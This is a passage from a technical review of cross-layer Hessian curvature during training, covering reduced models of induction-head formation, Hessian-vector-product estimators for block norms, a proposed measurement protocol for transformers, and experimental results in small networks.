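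They conclude that three parts interact: the first layer's previous-token copying, the match between queries and keys in the second layer, and the second layer's copying of the label to the output. A transition remained even when the first layer was fixed to copy perfectly. That transition must come from coupling within the second layer, which a diagonal block for the whole layer contains. When the label copying was fixed instead, the first layer and the match still had to form together, and the loss showed a small plateau followed by a drop about a quarter as long as the original. The circuit therefore has at least one coupling besides the cross-layer one. The evidence consists of loss curves from one small model, and the clamp on the first layer also made the remaining task easier, because it kept the copied tokens separate from the original ones.

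Singh and colleagues also warn against inferring such parts from checkpoints of ordinary training. In the three-factor model, a learns smoothly when b and c are fixed. But in ordinary training, both measures of a that they recorded at checkpoints changed abruptly, because a's progress depended on b and c. Similarly, a Hessian entry recorded at checkpoints can jump at a transition without having caused it.

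### An induction head with three parameters

The model of Muşat and colleagues is closer to a transformer, and each of its parameters has a definite role in the induction circuit. The input consists of N pairs of an item and a label, followed by a repeat of one item, and the network must output that item's label. Two attention layers with one head each feed a linear output layer. Each head has a single matrix in place of separate query and key matrices, and no value or output matrix. Each layer appends its result to the stream instead of adding it, so signals from different layers do not overlap. The position vectors are random, except that a label's position vector is that of its item with the two halves swapped, so attention can match the two. The loss is the squared error at the last position.

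With D-dimensional items and labels, this network has 28D² weights. Muşat and colleagues prove that training moves the weights along only 19 directions if it starts from zero weights and uses the whole data distribution at every step. The proof assumes that rotating all items, all labels or all position vectors together leaves the distribution unchanged. The average gradient must then be unchanged too, which allows only multiples of the identity and of the half-swapping matrix. This leaves 3 parameters in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

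The further reduction to three parameters is based on experiments, in which only one parameter in each layer became large during training. When Muşat and colleagues trained these three alone, the loss curve was almost the same, except that the drop came slightly earlier. The parameter α sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it, and β sets how strongly the query attends to a label that has picked up a matching item. The output weight γ sets how strongly the network passes on what the query has retrieved.

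To obtain a formula for the loss, Muşat and colleagues also assume that all input vectors are orthogonal and of length 1, that the query repeats the last item, and that no position attends to itself. The last label then gives its own item the attention weight

t = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2),

and the query gives that label the weight

s = e^(βt) / (e^(βt) + 2N − 1).

The other 2N − 1 positions share the remaining 1 − s equally. Since the output is γ times the weighted average of the retrieved vectors, the loss is

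L = (1 − γs)² + γ²(1 − s)²/(2N − 1).

The first term is the error along the correct label, and the second is the erroneous contribution from the other items and labels. The appendix of Muşat and colleagues contains the same expression multiplied out.

They prove that, for long contexts, γ is the first parameter to exceed ½, after a time proportional to N. Then β exceeds ½, followed by α, both after times proportional to N². An untrained network retrieves the average of everything in the context, which includes the right label, so increasing γ reduces the loss a little. An untrained first layer also gives each label a faint trace of its own item, which β can match. The gradient for α is zero while β is zero.

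### The Hessian along the training path

Muşat and colleagues do not compute the Hessian, but their loss determines it. The parameters α and β affect the loss only through the attention score y = βt. If L_y and L_yy are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to y, the cross entry for α and β is

H_αβ = L_y t(1 − t) + L_yy βt²(1 − t).

This entry is zero at α = β = γ = 0. If α and β stay at zero while γ rises, the entry changes in proportion to γ and reaches −(N − 1)/(N²(2N − 1)), or roughly −1/(2N²), at γ = 1. The output weight γ acts as the third factor c, so the coupling between the two attention layers is third order at first and appears in the Hessian only once γ is nonzero. The entry therefore grows in magnitude before either attention layer has learned much.

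The path of training also follows from the gradient equations. Muşat and colleagues show that α always changes β(1 − t) times as fast as β. Integrating from zero gives

α + (e^α − 1)/(2N − 2) = β²/2,

whatever γ does. The table shows the Hessian entries for α and β at points on this path for N = 10, with γ taken from a numerical solution of its own gradient equation. The top row idealises the start of the plateau, when γ has reached 1 and the other two parameters are still close to zero. All values are rounded.

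| α | β | γ | Loss | H_αα | H_ββ | H_αβ | Residual part of H_αβ | Gauss-Newton part of H_αβ | Normalised coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.0002 | −0.0047 | −0.0047 | 0 | undefined |
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.16 | 0.93 | −0.019 | −0.002 | −0.017 | −0.017 | 0.0002 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 1.43 | 0.85 | −0.072 | −0.013 | −0.065 | −0.069 | 0.004 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 1.81 | 0.54 | −0.028 | −0.024 | −0.135 | −0.197 | 0.062 | 5.2 |
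| 3.5 | 3.25 | 2.03 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 3.74 | 2.11 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5.14 | 1.19 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.9 |

The cross entry is about sixty times larger at α = 4, where the loss has almost vanished, than at the start of the plateau. It passes through zero in the middle of the drop in loss, where its negative residual part and positive Gauss-Newton part cancel. It shrinks again at the end, when nearly all of the query's attention is on the right label and small changes in the score barely affect the loss.

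The normalised coupling falls overall during the transition. It stays above 2 until the loss has roughly halved and is below 1 afterwards. The peak of 5.2 comes largely from the denominator, because both diagonal entries change sign between α = 3 and α = 3.5, and the ratio has no upper limit near a sign change.

Whether the coupling grows when the circuit forms therefore depends on the measure. Its absolute size increases greatly, but its size relative to the diagonal entries decreases. A single checkpoint in the middle of the drop could show almost no coupling. The same ratio computed from the Gauss-Newton part alone would show no change, because α and β move the output along the same line, so the ratio equals 1 wherever β is not zero.

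An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, would leave this path. The values are different off the path, but the absolute size of the cross entry and the normalised coupling can still move in opposite directions. For example, at α = 3, β = 5 and γ = 1, the diagonal entries are about 0.145 and 0.022. The cross entry is about −0.021, the sum of a residual part of −0.104 and a Gauss-Newton part of 0.082. Its absolute size is more than four times what it was at the start of the plateau, while the normalised coupling has fallen to 0.37.

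In this model, the block-diagonal approximation retains only about a twentieth of the strongest downward curvature in the plane of α and β at the start of the plateau. It retains nearly two thirds at α = 1 and α = 2, because once β is positive the first layer's softmax curves the loss downward along α alone. At α = 3, in the middle of the drop, it retains only about a sixth.

### Leaving the plateau without a saddle

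There is a serious objection to applying the two-weight argument to the induction model, because this model's plateau is not a saddle. At the saddle of the two-weight model the gradient is zero, so finding a direction that lowers the loss requires curvature. In the induction model, the derivative of the loss with respect to β at α = β = 0 and γ = 1 is −1/(2N²), or −0.005 for N = 10. Gradient descent therefore increases β from the start without help from negative curvature, and an optimiser that used a block-diagonal approximation would also receive this gradient.

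The objection has limited force because the slope is so small. If the loss kept falling at its initial rate of 0.005² per unit of time, it would take about 18,000 units to go from 0.95 to 0.5. Under gradient flow it takes about 250. The loss is still 0.93 after roughly 215 units, then drops to 0.07 within about 35 more. The fall can speed up only if the curvature along the gradient is negative, so the slope explains how the model leaves the plateau but not why the drop is abrupt.

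Part of that curvature comes from the second attention layer and the output layer alone. The second derivative with respect to β and γ, which couples these two layers, is also −1/(2N²) at the start of the plateau. Holding α at 0 during training isolates the first layer's contribution. The loss still reaches 0.5, because a large β can amplify the weak signal from the untrained first layer. But β must then grow to about 28 instead of 2.9, which takes about 2,250 time units, nine times as long.

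The gap widens as the context gets longer. With α held at 0, the time to halve the loss grows as N³, whereas Muşat and colleagues prove that all three parameters together pass ½ after a time proportional to N². The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of the cross entry, since fixing α also removes the curvature along α. However, α begins to move only through the cross entry, because its gradient near the start of the plateau is, to leading order, β times H_αβ.

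The objection rules out the claim that the model would be stuck without cross-layer curvature. It leaves open the weaker claim that the coupling between the attention layers determines most of the plateau's length and makes the circuit form as a joint change in both layers.

### Other reduced theories of induction

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, had already proposed a loss with three parameters that correspond to α, β and γ. He constructed it from the steps of the circuit instead of deriving it from a network's weights. His task is to classify the query into one of M labels, N of which appear in the context, and the loss is the cross-entropy. In the letters used above, it is

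L = log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (M − N)e^(−z′)),

with z = γ(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N), z′ = γe^y/(e^y + 2N) and y = βe^α/(e^α + N). The quantity z is the lead of the correct label over the other labels in the context, and z′ is its lead over the labels that do not appear there.

If M is larger than N, the origin is not a saddle. The derivative with respect to γ there is −(M − N)/(M(2N + 1)), or about −0.044 for M = 32 labels and N = 8 pairs, the values Reddy used in most of his experiments. The derivative is nonzero because the network can raise its accuracy from 1/M to 1/N without an induction head, by guessing any label in the context. The network learns this strategy slowly, but doing so increases γ, and β and α then rise quickly, as in the model of Muşat and colleagues.

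If M equals N, guessing from the context gives no advantage, and Reddy shows that the origin becomes a saddle. Expanding his loss there gives only one nonzero second derivative, the mixed derivative in β and γ, which equals −(N − 1)/(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)), or −0.0057 for N = 8. All the diagonal entries are zero, so the block-diagonal approximation is again the zero matrix, here in a model of an induction head. The nonzero derivative couples the second attention layer to the classifier. The first attention layer enters only at third order, so the block between the two attention layers is zero at this saddle too.

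In Reddy's simulations of this case, gradient descent from points near the origin led either to the induction solution or to a poor minimum, depending on the starting side. He also trained a somewhat larger model, in which an induction head with a few attention parameters feeds a multi-layer classifier, with M = N = 8. This model reached the induction solution with two of six random seeds and settled slowly into a worse one with the other four. His full two-layer network learned the task reliably only when M was larger than N. Whether the plateau is a saddle can therefore depend on whether the data allow a simpler strategy that produces an early gradient.

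Reddy's loss leaves out the randomness of training, the finite size of the embeddings and the irrelevant items that the query also retrieves. He suggests that tying the classifier's weights to the token embeddings, as is common in language models, might make the slow phase unnecessary by aligning the two from the start. In the reduced models this amounts to starting with a positive γ. The entry for α and β would then be nonzero from the first step, so its appearance could not be used to detect a transition.

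In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trace the plateau to a different product of weights. They reduce a two-layer transformer to six parameters and train it both to copy the token two places before the current one, which needs no induction head, and to reproduce the output of an ideal induction head. The first layer learns to retrieve the previous token, then stays fixed while the second layer trains.

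They prove that the second stage has four phases. The network learns most of the simple copying task quickly, stalls on the induction task, learns it suddenly and then converges. The stall lasts for a time proportional to the context length times log(1/σ), where σ is the initial size of the parameters. It occurs because the induction head's query and key weights start small and multiply each other, so each grows slowly while the other is small. This is the two-weight example within a single head, with the same logarithmic escape time. The first layer does not move during the stall or the sudden learning that follows, so the escape direction lies entirely in the second layer's diagonal block and curvature between the layers does not contribute.

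The reduced models of Wang and colleagues and of Muşat and colleagues each leave out the coupling that the other theory relies on. Muşat and colleagues merge the query and key matrices, so no saddle can form between them, while Wang and colleagues train one layer at a time, which prevents any interaction between layers. A standard transformer has both couplings, which fits the clamping result that a transition persists even with a perfect first layer. An abrupt drop in the loss is therefore not by itself evidence of strong cross-layer curvature, and negative curvature in the induction head's own diagonal block would not be evidence against it.

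## How cross-layer blocks are measured

The reduced models have a formula for every Hessian entry, but a transformer with millions of weights does not, and its Hessian is too large to store. Researchers can still estimate the size of any block because automatic differentiation software can multiply the Hessian by a chosen vector without forming the matrix.

### Probing one block

Choose a vector v with one entry for each weight and hold it fixed. The product g·v is then a single number that depends on the weights, and differentiating it gives Hv, the Hessian-vector product. Pearlmutter published this method in 1994. Four steps extract one block with it:

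1. Draw a random vector z with one entry for each weight in layer j.
2. Pad z with zeros for the weights of all other layers.
3. Multiply the padded vector by the Hessian.
4. Keep the entries of the result that belong to layer i.

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector that equals z on layer j's parameters and zero elsewhere gives H_ij z in the entries for layer i. The other entries are the products of z with the remaining blocks in column j, including the diagonal block H_jj, so one Hessian-vector product gives the product of z with every block in that column.

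Hutchinson's estimator turns such probes into a norm. Write A for the block and M for AᵀA. The squared Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F² is the sum of the squares of all entries of A, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries of M. If each entry of z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, then

‖Az‖² = Σ_k M_kk + Σ_{k≠l} M_kl z_k z_l.

The first sum equals ‖A‖_F², and the second averages to zero over many draws of z, so the mean of ‖Az‖² over several probes estimates ‖A‖_F². For example, the block with rows (2, −2) and (−1, 0) has squared norm 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The probe (1, 1) gives Az = (0, −1) and ‖Az‖² = 1, while the probe (1, −1) gives Az = (4, −1) and ‖Az‖² = 17. The other two probes are the negatives of these and give the same values, so the average over all four is 9, although each single probe is off by 8.

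The estimate's error depends on how the strength of the block A is spread over directions. The spectral norm ‖A‖₂ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector, and the ratio D = ‖A‖_F²/‖A‖₂² is the stable rank. D equals 1 for a block that acts in a single direction and rises when many directions have similar strength. With m probes, the standard deviation of the estimate of ‖A‖_F² is at most a fraction √(2/(mD)) of the true value. With D = 1 and the 30 probes that Bolshim and Kugaevskikh use by default, this bound is 26% of ‖A‖_F², or about 13% of ‖A‖_F. Halving the error takes four times as many probes.

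Power iteration estimates the spectral norm. It starts from a random vector q in layer j's coordinates, computes p = Aq, replaces q with Aᵀp, rescales q to length 1 and repeats. The vector q turns towards the direction that A lengthens most, and ‖Aq‖ approaches ‖A‖₂ from below. For the block above, starting from (1, 0), ‖Aq‖ is 2.24 at first and 2.917 after one round, against a true value of 2.921. The same Hessian-vector product code computes Aᵀp. Because the Hessian is symmetric, padding p with zeros outside layer i, multiplying by the Hessian and keeping layer j's entries gives H_ji p = Aᵀp.

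The K-composition term in the coupling between the later head's W_K and the earlier head's W_O′ is the trace of ΔW_K ΔW_O′ W_V′TW_Qᵀ, where T is the data average that determines whether the term survives. ΔW_K must read the same stream dimension that ΔW_O′ writes, so this part of the block consists of one copy of the small matrix W_V′TW_Qᵀ for each of the d stream dimensions. Its Frobenius norm is √d times that of the small matrix, while its spectral norm is the same as the small matrix's. With d = 128, the Frobenius norm is at least 11 times the spectral norm. The two norms are nearly equal for a Gauss-Newton part with only one strong direction, so the Frobenius norm gives the K-composition term more weight relative to such a part than the spectral norm does. Because of the copies, D is at least 128, so 30 probes determine the term's squared norm to within about 2%. A single backward pass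 that records the score gradients γ_ij gives T, and so the whole term, without random probes.

### Cost, and separating the two parts

A Hessian-vector product takes a fixed number of passes through the network, however many weights there are. This is usually estimated at two to four backward passes, though Bolshim and Kugaevskikh warn that the figure depends on the implementation. A cruder method computes only two gradients, one at θ and one at θ + εv for a small ε, and divides their difference by ε, which introduces rounding and truncation errors.

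With m probes and T rounds of power iteration, estimating both norms of one block takes m + 2T + 1 Hessian-vector products. In a twelve-layer network, 30 probes per layer estimate the Frobenius norms of all 144 blocks in 360 products. Computing the exact Hessian would take one product per weight. The software also stores activations during differentiation, so the memory required can be much larger than the weights alone.

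To multiply the Gauss-Newton part by a vector z, forward differentiation first gives J_j z, the change in the outputs when layer j's weights move along z. Multiplying by S and passing the result back through the network then gives J_iᵀSJ_j z, which takes about as much compute as a Hessian-vector product. Subtracting this from the full block's product with the same z gives the residual part times z, and averaging the squared length of that difference over z gives the residual part's squared norm. Subtracting the Gauss-Newton part's norm from the full block's norm would not give the same number, because the two parts can cancel.

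### Summary numbers

**Block norm.** The Frobenius norm ‖H_ij‖_F measures the absolute size of the coupling. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh call this norm inter-layer resonance and compute it for activation blocks.

**Normalised coupling** divides the block norm by √(‖H_ii‖_F ‖H_jj‖_F). Sampling error can push an estimate above 1 even for a Gauss-Newton matrix, whose true ratio cannot exceed 1. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh recommend reporting such values with their uncertainty instead of capping them at 1, which would also remove true values above 1 in the full Hessian.

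The **off-block share** is the norm of everything the block-diagonal approximation discards, divided by the norm of the whole matrix. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) computes it for the Gauss-Newton matrix G, as ‖G − G_block‖_F/‖G‖_F, but the same formula works for the Hessian. The share is a single number for the entire network, and it grows with depth even if the coupling between each pair of layers stays the same. If all diagonal blocks have equal norms and every pair of layers has a normalised coupling of 0.3, the share is 0.29 for two layers and 0.71 for twelve.

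**Layer-by-layer interaction matrix.** Wolinski (2023), in *Gathering and Exploiting Higher-Order Information when Training Large Structured Models*, replaces random probes with the direction in which training is moving. If u is the update direction and u_i is its part in layer i, the matrix has the entries

H̄_ij = u_iᵀ H_ij u_j.

Each entry is a single number, so a model with a million weights in 20 groups has a 20 by 20 matrix instead of a trillion Hessian entries. Computing the matrix takes one Hessian-vector product per group. The result has no probe error but still depends on the data. In experiments on two image classifiers, Wolinski used the gradient on the full training set as the direction and treated each layer's weights and biases as separate groups.

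If layer i takes a step of size η_i against u_i, the loss changes to second order by −Σ_i η_i u_i·g_i + ½ Σ_ij η_i η_j H̄_ij. Wolinski uses this expression to derive a learning rate for each layer. When u is the gradient, the entries of H̄ add up to gᵀHg, whose sign determines whether the decrease in loss speeds up or slows down under gradient flow. The off-diagonal entries give the cross-layer blocks' contribution to this sum, so H̄ is the most direct measure of whether coupling between layers produces an abrupt drop in the loss.

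It is limited to one direction. At the saddle of the two-weight model the gradient is zero, so every entry of H̄ is zero even though the cross entry of the Hessian is −1. Just off the saddle, dividing H̄_ij by ‖u_i‖‖u_j‖ gives the curvature per unit of movement, which recovers the −1.

These numbers can move in opposite directions. Suppose a network has two layers with two weights each, and the update direction is 1 in every weight. At one checkpoint, the diagonal blocks are diag(8, 0) and diag(0, 0.5), and the cross-layer block has rows (0, 0) and (−2, 0). At a later checkpoint, the diagonal blocks are diag(6, 0) and diag(0, 6), and the cross-layer block has rows (2, −2) and (−1, 0), as in the probe example.

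| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Block norm | 2 | 3 |
| Normalised coupling | 1 | 0.5 |
| Off-block share | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Wolinski's cross entry | −2 | −1 |

The block norm and the off-block share rise, while the normalised coupling and the size of Wolinski's entry halve. The normalised coupling falls because the second layer's own curvature has grown from 0.5 to 6. The off-block share rises because the cross-layer block has grown while the total curvature on the diagonal has hardly changed. Wolinski's entry shrinks because the 2 and the −2 cancel along this update.

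The earlier checkpoint also shows why the choice of weights matters. The −2 entry couples two weights that have no curvature of their own, so the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −2 in their plane. The normalised coupling is only 1 because the denominator comes from other weights in the same layers. In a transformer, a layer-level block would likewise include every head in the layer, which is a reason to measure pairs of heads instead.

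### Sources of error

The training loss is an average over examples, so its Hessian block is the average of the blocks for single examples. If the cross entry is 1 on one example and −1 on another, the average block is zero, but the average of the two norms is 1. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh stress that they measure the norm of the average, while their bounds on decay with distance apply to each example separately. The norm of the average is the right quantity for the claim about training, because the optimiser reduces the average loss. The average of the norms shows whether two heads interact on individual texts, even if those interactions cancel overall.

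Small samples cause the opposite problem. If blocks for single examples scatter around their mean with variance V (the expected squared distance in Frobenius norm), the squared norm of an average over B examples exceeds the true value by V/B on average. With V = 1 and B = 32, a block whose true value is zero would have a measured norm of about 0.18. More probes don't remove this error. Multiplying blocks A₁ and A₂ from two separate batches by the same probe z largely does, because the average of (A₁z)·(A₂z) is the squared norm of the true block. Individual estimates can then be negative, which indicates that the signal is smaller than the noise.

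Hong and colleagues compute the off-block share from the Gauss-Newton matrix alone, which leaves out the residual part of the Hessian. In the two-weight model with a = b, the Gauss-Newton matrix has four equal entries, so its off-block share is 0.71 at every point after the origin. The off-block share of the full Hessian starts at 1, falls to 0 at ab = ½ and rises to 0.71 at the minimum. A researcher who tracked only the Gauss-Newton share would see no change during the transition.

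Omitting the residual part affects cross-layer blocks most, because in a network with piecewise-linear activations the residual part lies entirely in those blocks. Hong and colleagues also report the residual share of the whole Hessian, ‖H − G‖_F/‖H‖_F. For single blocks, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh divide the norm of the residual part by the norm of the Gauss-Newton part and call this ratio the GN-Gap. It measures only size, so a large value does not by itself show negative curvature.

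If the later of two measured activations feeds directly into a linear output layer, the residual part of their activation block is exactly zero, whatever nonlinearities come earlier, which is useful for checking the code. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh also checked that the GN-Gap vanishes, up to rounding error, in ReLU networks without normalisation. But a zero in an activation block does not imply a zero in the corresponding weight block.

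Each round of power iteration multiplies a vector by the block and then by the block's transpose, and the method works only if the second product uses the true transpose. For weight blocks, the symmetry of the Hessian guarantees this. For activation blocks, the Hessian treats small additions to each activation as independent, even though a later activation is a function of an earlier one. Swapping the order of differentiation in the code does not preserve that independence. In the corrected version of their paper, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh report that their original code had this fault. Some of its stable ranks were below 1, which is impossible for a nonzero block, though sampling and rounding errors may have contributed. They no longer treat the affected values as evidence about rank. Their Frobenius norms and coupling values are unaffected because these need only the forward product.

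The error can be detected by checking that p·(Aq) equals (Aᵀp)·q, up to rounding, for random vectors p and q. Blocks too small to resolve need a separate label instead of a stable rank of zero, because even a tiny multiple of the identity matrix has the same stable rank as the identity.

If a linear or ReLU network has no biases, multiplying all weights of one layer by 2 and dividing those of the next by 2 doesn't change its output. But this rescaling divides the first layer's diagonal block by 4, multiplies the second's by 4 and leaves the cross-layer block between them unchanged. For the earlier checkpoint in the table, the diagonal norms change from 8 and 0.5 to 2 and 2. The normalised coupling stays at 1, but the off-block share rises from 0.33 to 0.71 even though the network computes the same function.

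Rescaling the weights can also change raw norms. An attention head depends on W_O and W_V only through their product, so doubling W_V and halving W_O leaves its output the same but doubles the norm of every cross-layer block that involves W_O. The normalised coupling between W_O and a matrix in another layer doesn't change. It can change if the block contains both W_V and W_O, because the two are scaled differently. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh prove that their activation version of the normalised coupling is invariant when a compensating change of scale leaves the loss the same for all small perturbations, not only at the current activations. They don't claim this for arbitrary rescaling of weights.

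Wolinski shows that rescaling each layer's weights does not change the training path of the learning-rate method if the update direction is the gradient or a running average of gradients. Rescaling does change the individual entries of H̄ if u is the gradient, because the gradient scales inversely to the weights, but not if u is the actual displacement of the weights and is rescaled with them.

### A protocol for the induction transition

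Bolshim and Kugaevskikh present changes in their metrics during training as descriptive measurements, not as established indicators of a transition. To test whether cross-layer blocks grow when an induction circuit forms, researchers have to connect the measurements to specific heads and compare them with cases in which the circuit is absent.

The simplest suitable network is a two-layer attention-only transformer without normalisation. Its softmax is smooth, so second derivatives exist everywhere, and a first-layer head can influence a second-layer head only through the residual stream. With a 128-dimensional stream and eight heads of dimension 16 per layer, each of a head's four matrices has 2,048 weights. The block between a first-layer head's value and output weights and a second-layer head's query and key weights is therefore 4,096 by 4,096. This is small enough to compute exactly, using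 4,096 Hessian-vector products, at each of a few checkpoints to check the random-probe estimates.

**Checkpoints.** A first run uses the prefix-matching score and the loss on repeated tokens to locate the transition. A second run with the same random seed saves about 100 checkpoints across that window. They need to be close together because the cross entry in the three-parameter model passes through zero in the middle of the loss drop, and sparse checkpoints could miss the rise on either side. The learning rate should be constant well before the window begins, so that the effects of its ramp are not mistaken for the transition. For Wolinski's matrix, each checkpoint must also store the optimiser's next update, which for Adam differs from the gradient.

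The previous-token and induction heads can be identified from their attention patterns at the end of training, and the connected pairs from their composition scores. Several heads can share each role, so the measurements should cover all 64 pairs of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. Within each pair, the norm should be computed separately for each of the four blocks that couple W_O′ or W_V′ with W_K or W_Q. The coupling between W_O′ and W_K is the most likely to appear before the circuit works.

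All the cross-layer and diagonal norms at a checkpoint are measured with 30 probes for each of the 16 heads. The probes are placed in the value and output weights of the first-layer heads and in the query and key weights of the second-layer heads. Each probe needs a Hessian product and a Gauss-Newton product on each of two separate batches. For 100 checkpoints this comes to 192,000 products, or roughly 400,000 to 800,000 backward passes, which is comparable to a moderately long training run of a small model. The Hessian should be computed on the training distribution, with a second set of measurements on repeated random tokens to show the circuit's own task more clearly.

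**Control pairs.** One set of controls pairs the previous-token head with second-layer heads that do not use its output, and another pairs the induction head with first-layer heads whose output it does not use. These pairs go through the same training as the circuit's own pair. If their coupling rises as much, the rise reflects a general change in curvature or in how the layers compose. Heads that do not compose can still have a large Gauss-Newton coupling, so the residual part also has to be compared on its own.

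**Runs without induction.** The best control is a training run with the same data and architecture that ends without an induction head. Trying different random seeds may produce one, since most seeds in Reddy's simulations missed the induction solution when the task allowed no simpler strategy. If every seed forms the head, training on text without repeated passages would prevent the circuit from forming, but it would also change the loss and therefore the Hessian. Another check is to lengthen the context. The theory of Muşat and colleagues predicts a later transition for longer contexts, so a rise in coupling tied to the circuit should also come later.

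The summary number has to be chosen before the measurements are made, because the three-parameter model predicts that the absolute coupling rises sharply while the normalised coupling falls. A rise in the block norm of the circuit's pair would support the absolute version of the claim if it begins before or during the drop in loss, exceeds the rise in the control pairs by more than the sampling error, and does not occur in the runs without induction. The experiment needs several seeds, with each run aligned to the step at which its prefix-matching score reaches half its final value.

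A test of whether a block-diagonal method misses the circuit should compare the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian restricted to the two heads' weights, with and without the cross-layer blocks, because growth in the coupling alone would not show this. Power iteration finds this eigenvalue after the largest eigenvalue is subtracted from every diagonal entry, which makes the most negative direction dominant. If the lowest eigenvalue is about as negative without the cross-layer blocks as with them, the diagonal blocks already contain the downward curvature, however much the coupling has grown.

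## Measurements in small networks during training

Three groups have measured cross-layer curvature at several points in training, mostly in networks small enough for exact calculation. Their main results seem to conflict. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh found that cross-layer blocks grew about tenfold, while Hong and colleagues found that the share of curvature between layers fell slightly. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, saw a cross-layer pattern disappear. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups measured different parts of the Hessian in different ways. None of them looked for a multi-layer circuit, and nearly all of their networks lack attention.

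### Distance between layers in image classifiers

Bolshim and Kugaevskikh trained fully connected networks with 8, 10 and 12 layers of 64 units on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the plain networks each layer fed only the next one, while the residual networks also had skip connections. They trained each design for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) with five random seeds. Before training, halfway through and at the end, they measured activation blocks rather than the weight blocks that an optimiser would use.

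In the plain networks, the norm of a block fell roughly exponentially with the distance between the two layers it couples. A linear fit to the log of the norm explained more than 91% of the variation, both before and after training. Normalised coupling also fell, from 1 for a layer with itself to 0.24 at the greatest distance in the untrained 12-layer network. In the residual networks, the norm fell by only about 2% per layer, or about a fifth over eleven layers.

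Training raised the norms from around 0.1 to around 1, which Bolshim and Kugaevskikh attribute to a general growth in curvature. The norms of the diagonal blocks also rose, so the increase is not specific to pairs of different layers. Normalised coupling, which removes much of this common growth, rose in the plain networks and fell in the residual ones.

A separate experiment measured one such shift in six-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100, with a middle layer of between 4 and 512 units. The coupling between layers on opposite sides of the middle layer rose during training at all eight widths, from 0.21 to 0.37 at the narrowest and from 0.77 to 0.88 at the widest. The networks reached only 9% to 23% accuracy. After training, those with a wider middle layer had larger normalised coupling but smaller raw norms, so the two measures would rank the networks in opposite orders.

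The experiment does not establish that skip connections make layers more independent as training proceeds, because the plain networks also used layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, and the residual networks did not. Changes in how strongly one layer's output affects a later one do not explain the contrast either, since this influence strengthened in both designs while the coupling rose in only one. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh measured the influence by the average exponential rate at which a small disturbance grows per layer. In the 8-layer networks, this rate rose from −0.02 to 0.08 without skip connections and from 0.02 to 0.04 with them.

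Their larger experiment used ResNet-18, a convolutional image network with about 11 million weights, and a version without the identity skip connections. They divided the network into segments and estimated the Hessian blocks between the segments' outputs with 30 random probes and 32 images. The table gives the normalised coupling before training for two activation functions, the piecewise-linear ReLU and the smooth SiLU.

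| Segments apart | ReLU, with skips | ReLU, without skips | SiLU, with skips | SiLU, without skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.08 | below 0.01 |

In the ReLU network without skips, the raw norm of the cross-layer block at a distance of four segments was about 627 times smaller than the average diagonal norm, although the coupling was still 0.58. Dividing the cross-layer norm by the coupling gives a geometric mean of about 0.00006 for the two corresponding diagonal norms, compared with an average of 0.02 over all diagonal blocks. Distant layers can therefore have a very small cross-layer block and still be strongly coupled relative to their own curvature. In the ReLU network with skips, the norm did not fall with distance.

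A transformer's residual stream also consists of skip connections, so the cross-layer block for two heads is not necessarily small when the heads are several layers apart. However, these networks have no attention and no stream that all layers share at full width, and the values in the table are for random weights.

### The residual part during training

The K-composition term, which couples the two heads of an induction circuit, belongs to the residual part of the Hessian. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh tracked the ratio of the residual part's size to that of the Gauss-Newton part in six-layer fully connected networks with five activation functions. With layer normalisation, the ratio fell during training with every activation function, from 0.62 to 0.20 with ReLU and from 2.30 to 0.52 with GELU, a smooth activation common in language models.

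Without layer normalisation, the networks with smooth activations barely learned, reaching 10% to 12% accuracy when guessing gives 10%. Their ratios fell by less than a tenth. This fits the theory that the residual part shrinks as the errors shrink, although removing the normalisation also changed the residual part directly.

The ratio of the residual norm to the Gauss-Newton norm can fall even while the residual norm grows. Another network split into two parallel branches, then joined their outputs and applied a linear map and SiLU. In the block between the last layers of the two branches, the residual norm nearly quadrupled during training, from 0.0068 to 0.025. Its ratio to the Gauss-Newton norm fell from 1.33 to 0.08, which implies that the Gauss-Newton norm grew roughly sixtyfold.

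The only attention model in these experiments has one head, 785 weights and inputs of eight tokens. It learns to predict a number from random vectors under a squared-error loss. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh computed the exact Hessian block between the head's queries and keys on 64 examples.

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the full block | 0.0092 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| Norm of the Gauss-Newton part | 0.00017 | 0.00007 | 0.00009 |
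| Residual norm divided by Gauss-Newton norm | 57.5 | 79.9 | 69.3 |

The last row gives the ratio averaged over five seeds, with standard deviations between 16 and 23. In a fully connected ReLU network of similar size trained on the same task, the corresponding ratio between two layers was zero up to rounding error.

The structure of attention may explain why the Gauss-Newton part is so small. The output's sensitivity to the queries is proportional to the keys, and its sensitivity to the keys is proportional to the queries. The Gauss-Newton part multiplies these sensitivities, so it contains both queries and keys as factors, while the residual term from multiplying queries by keys contains neither. K-composition has a similar asymmetry, because the coupling between the later head's W_K and the earlier head's W_O′ does not contain their product.

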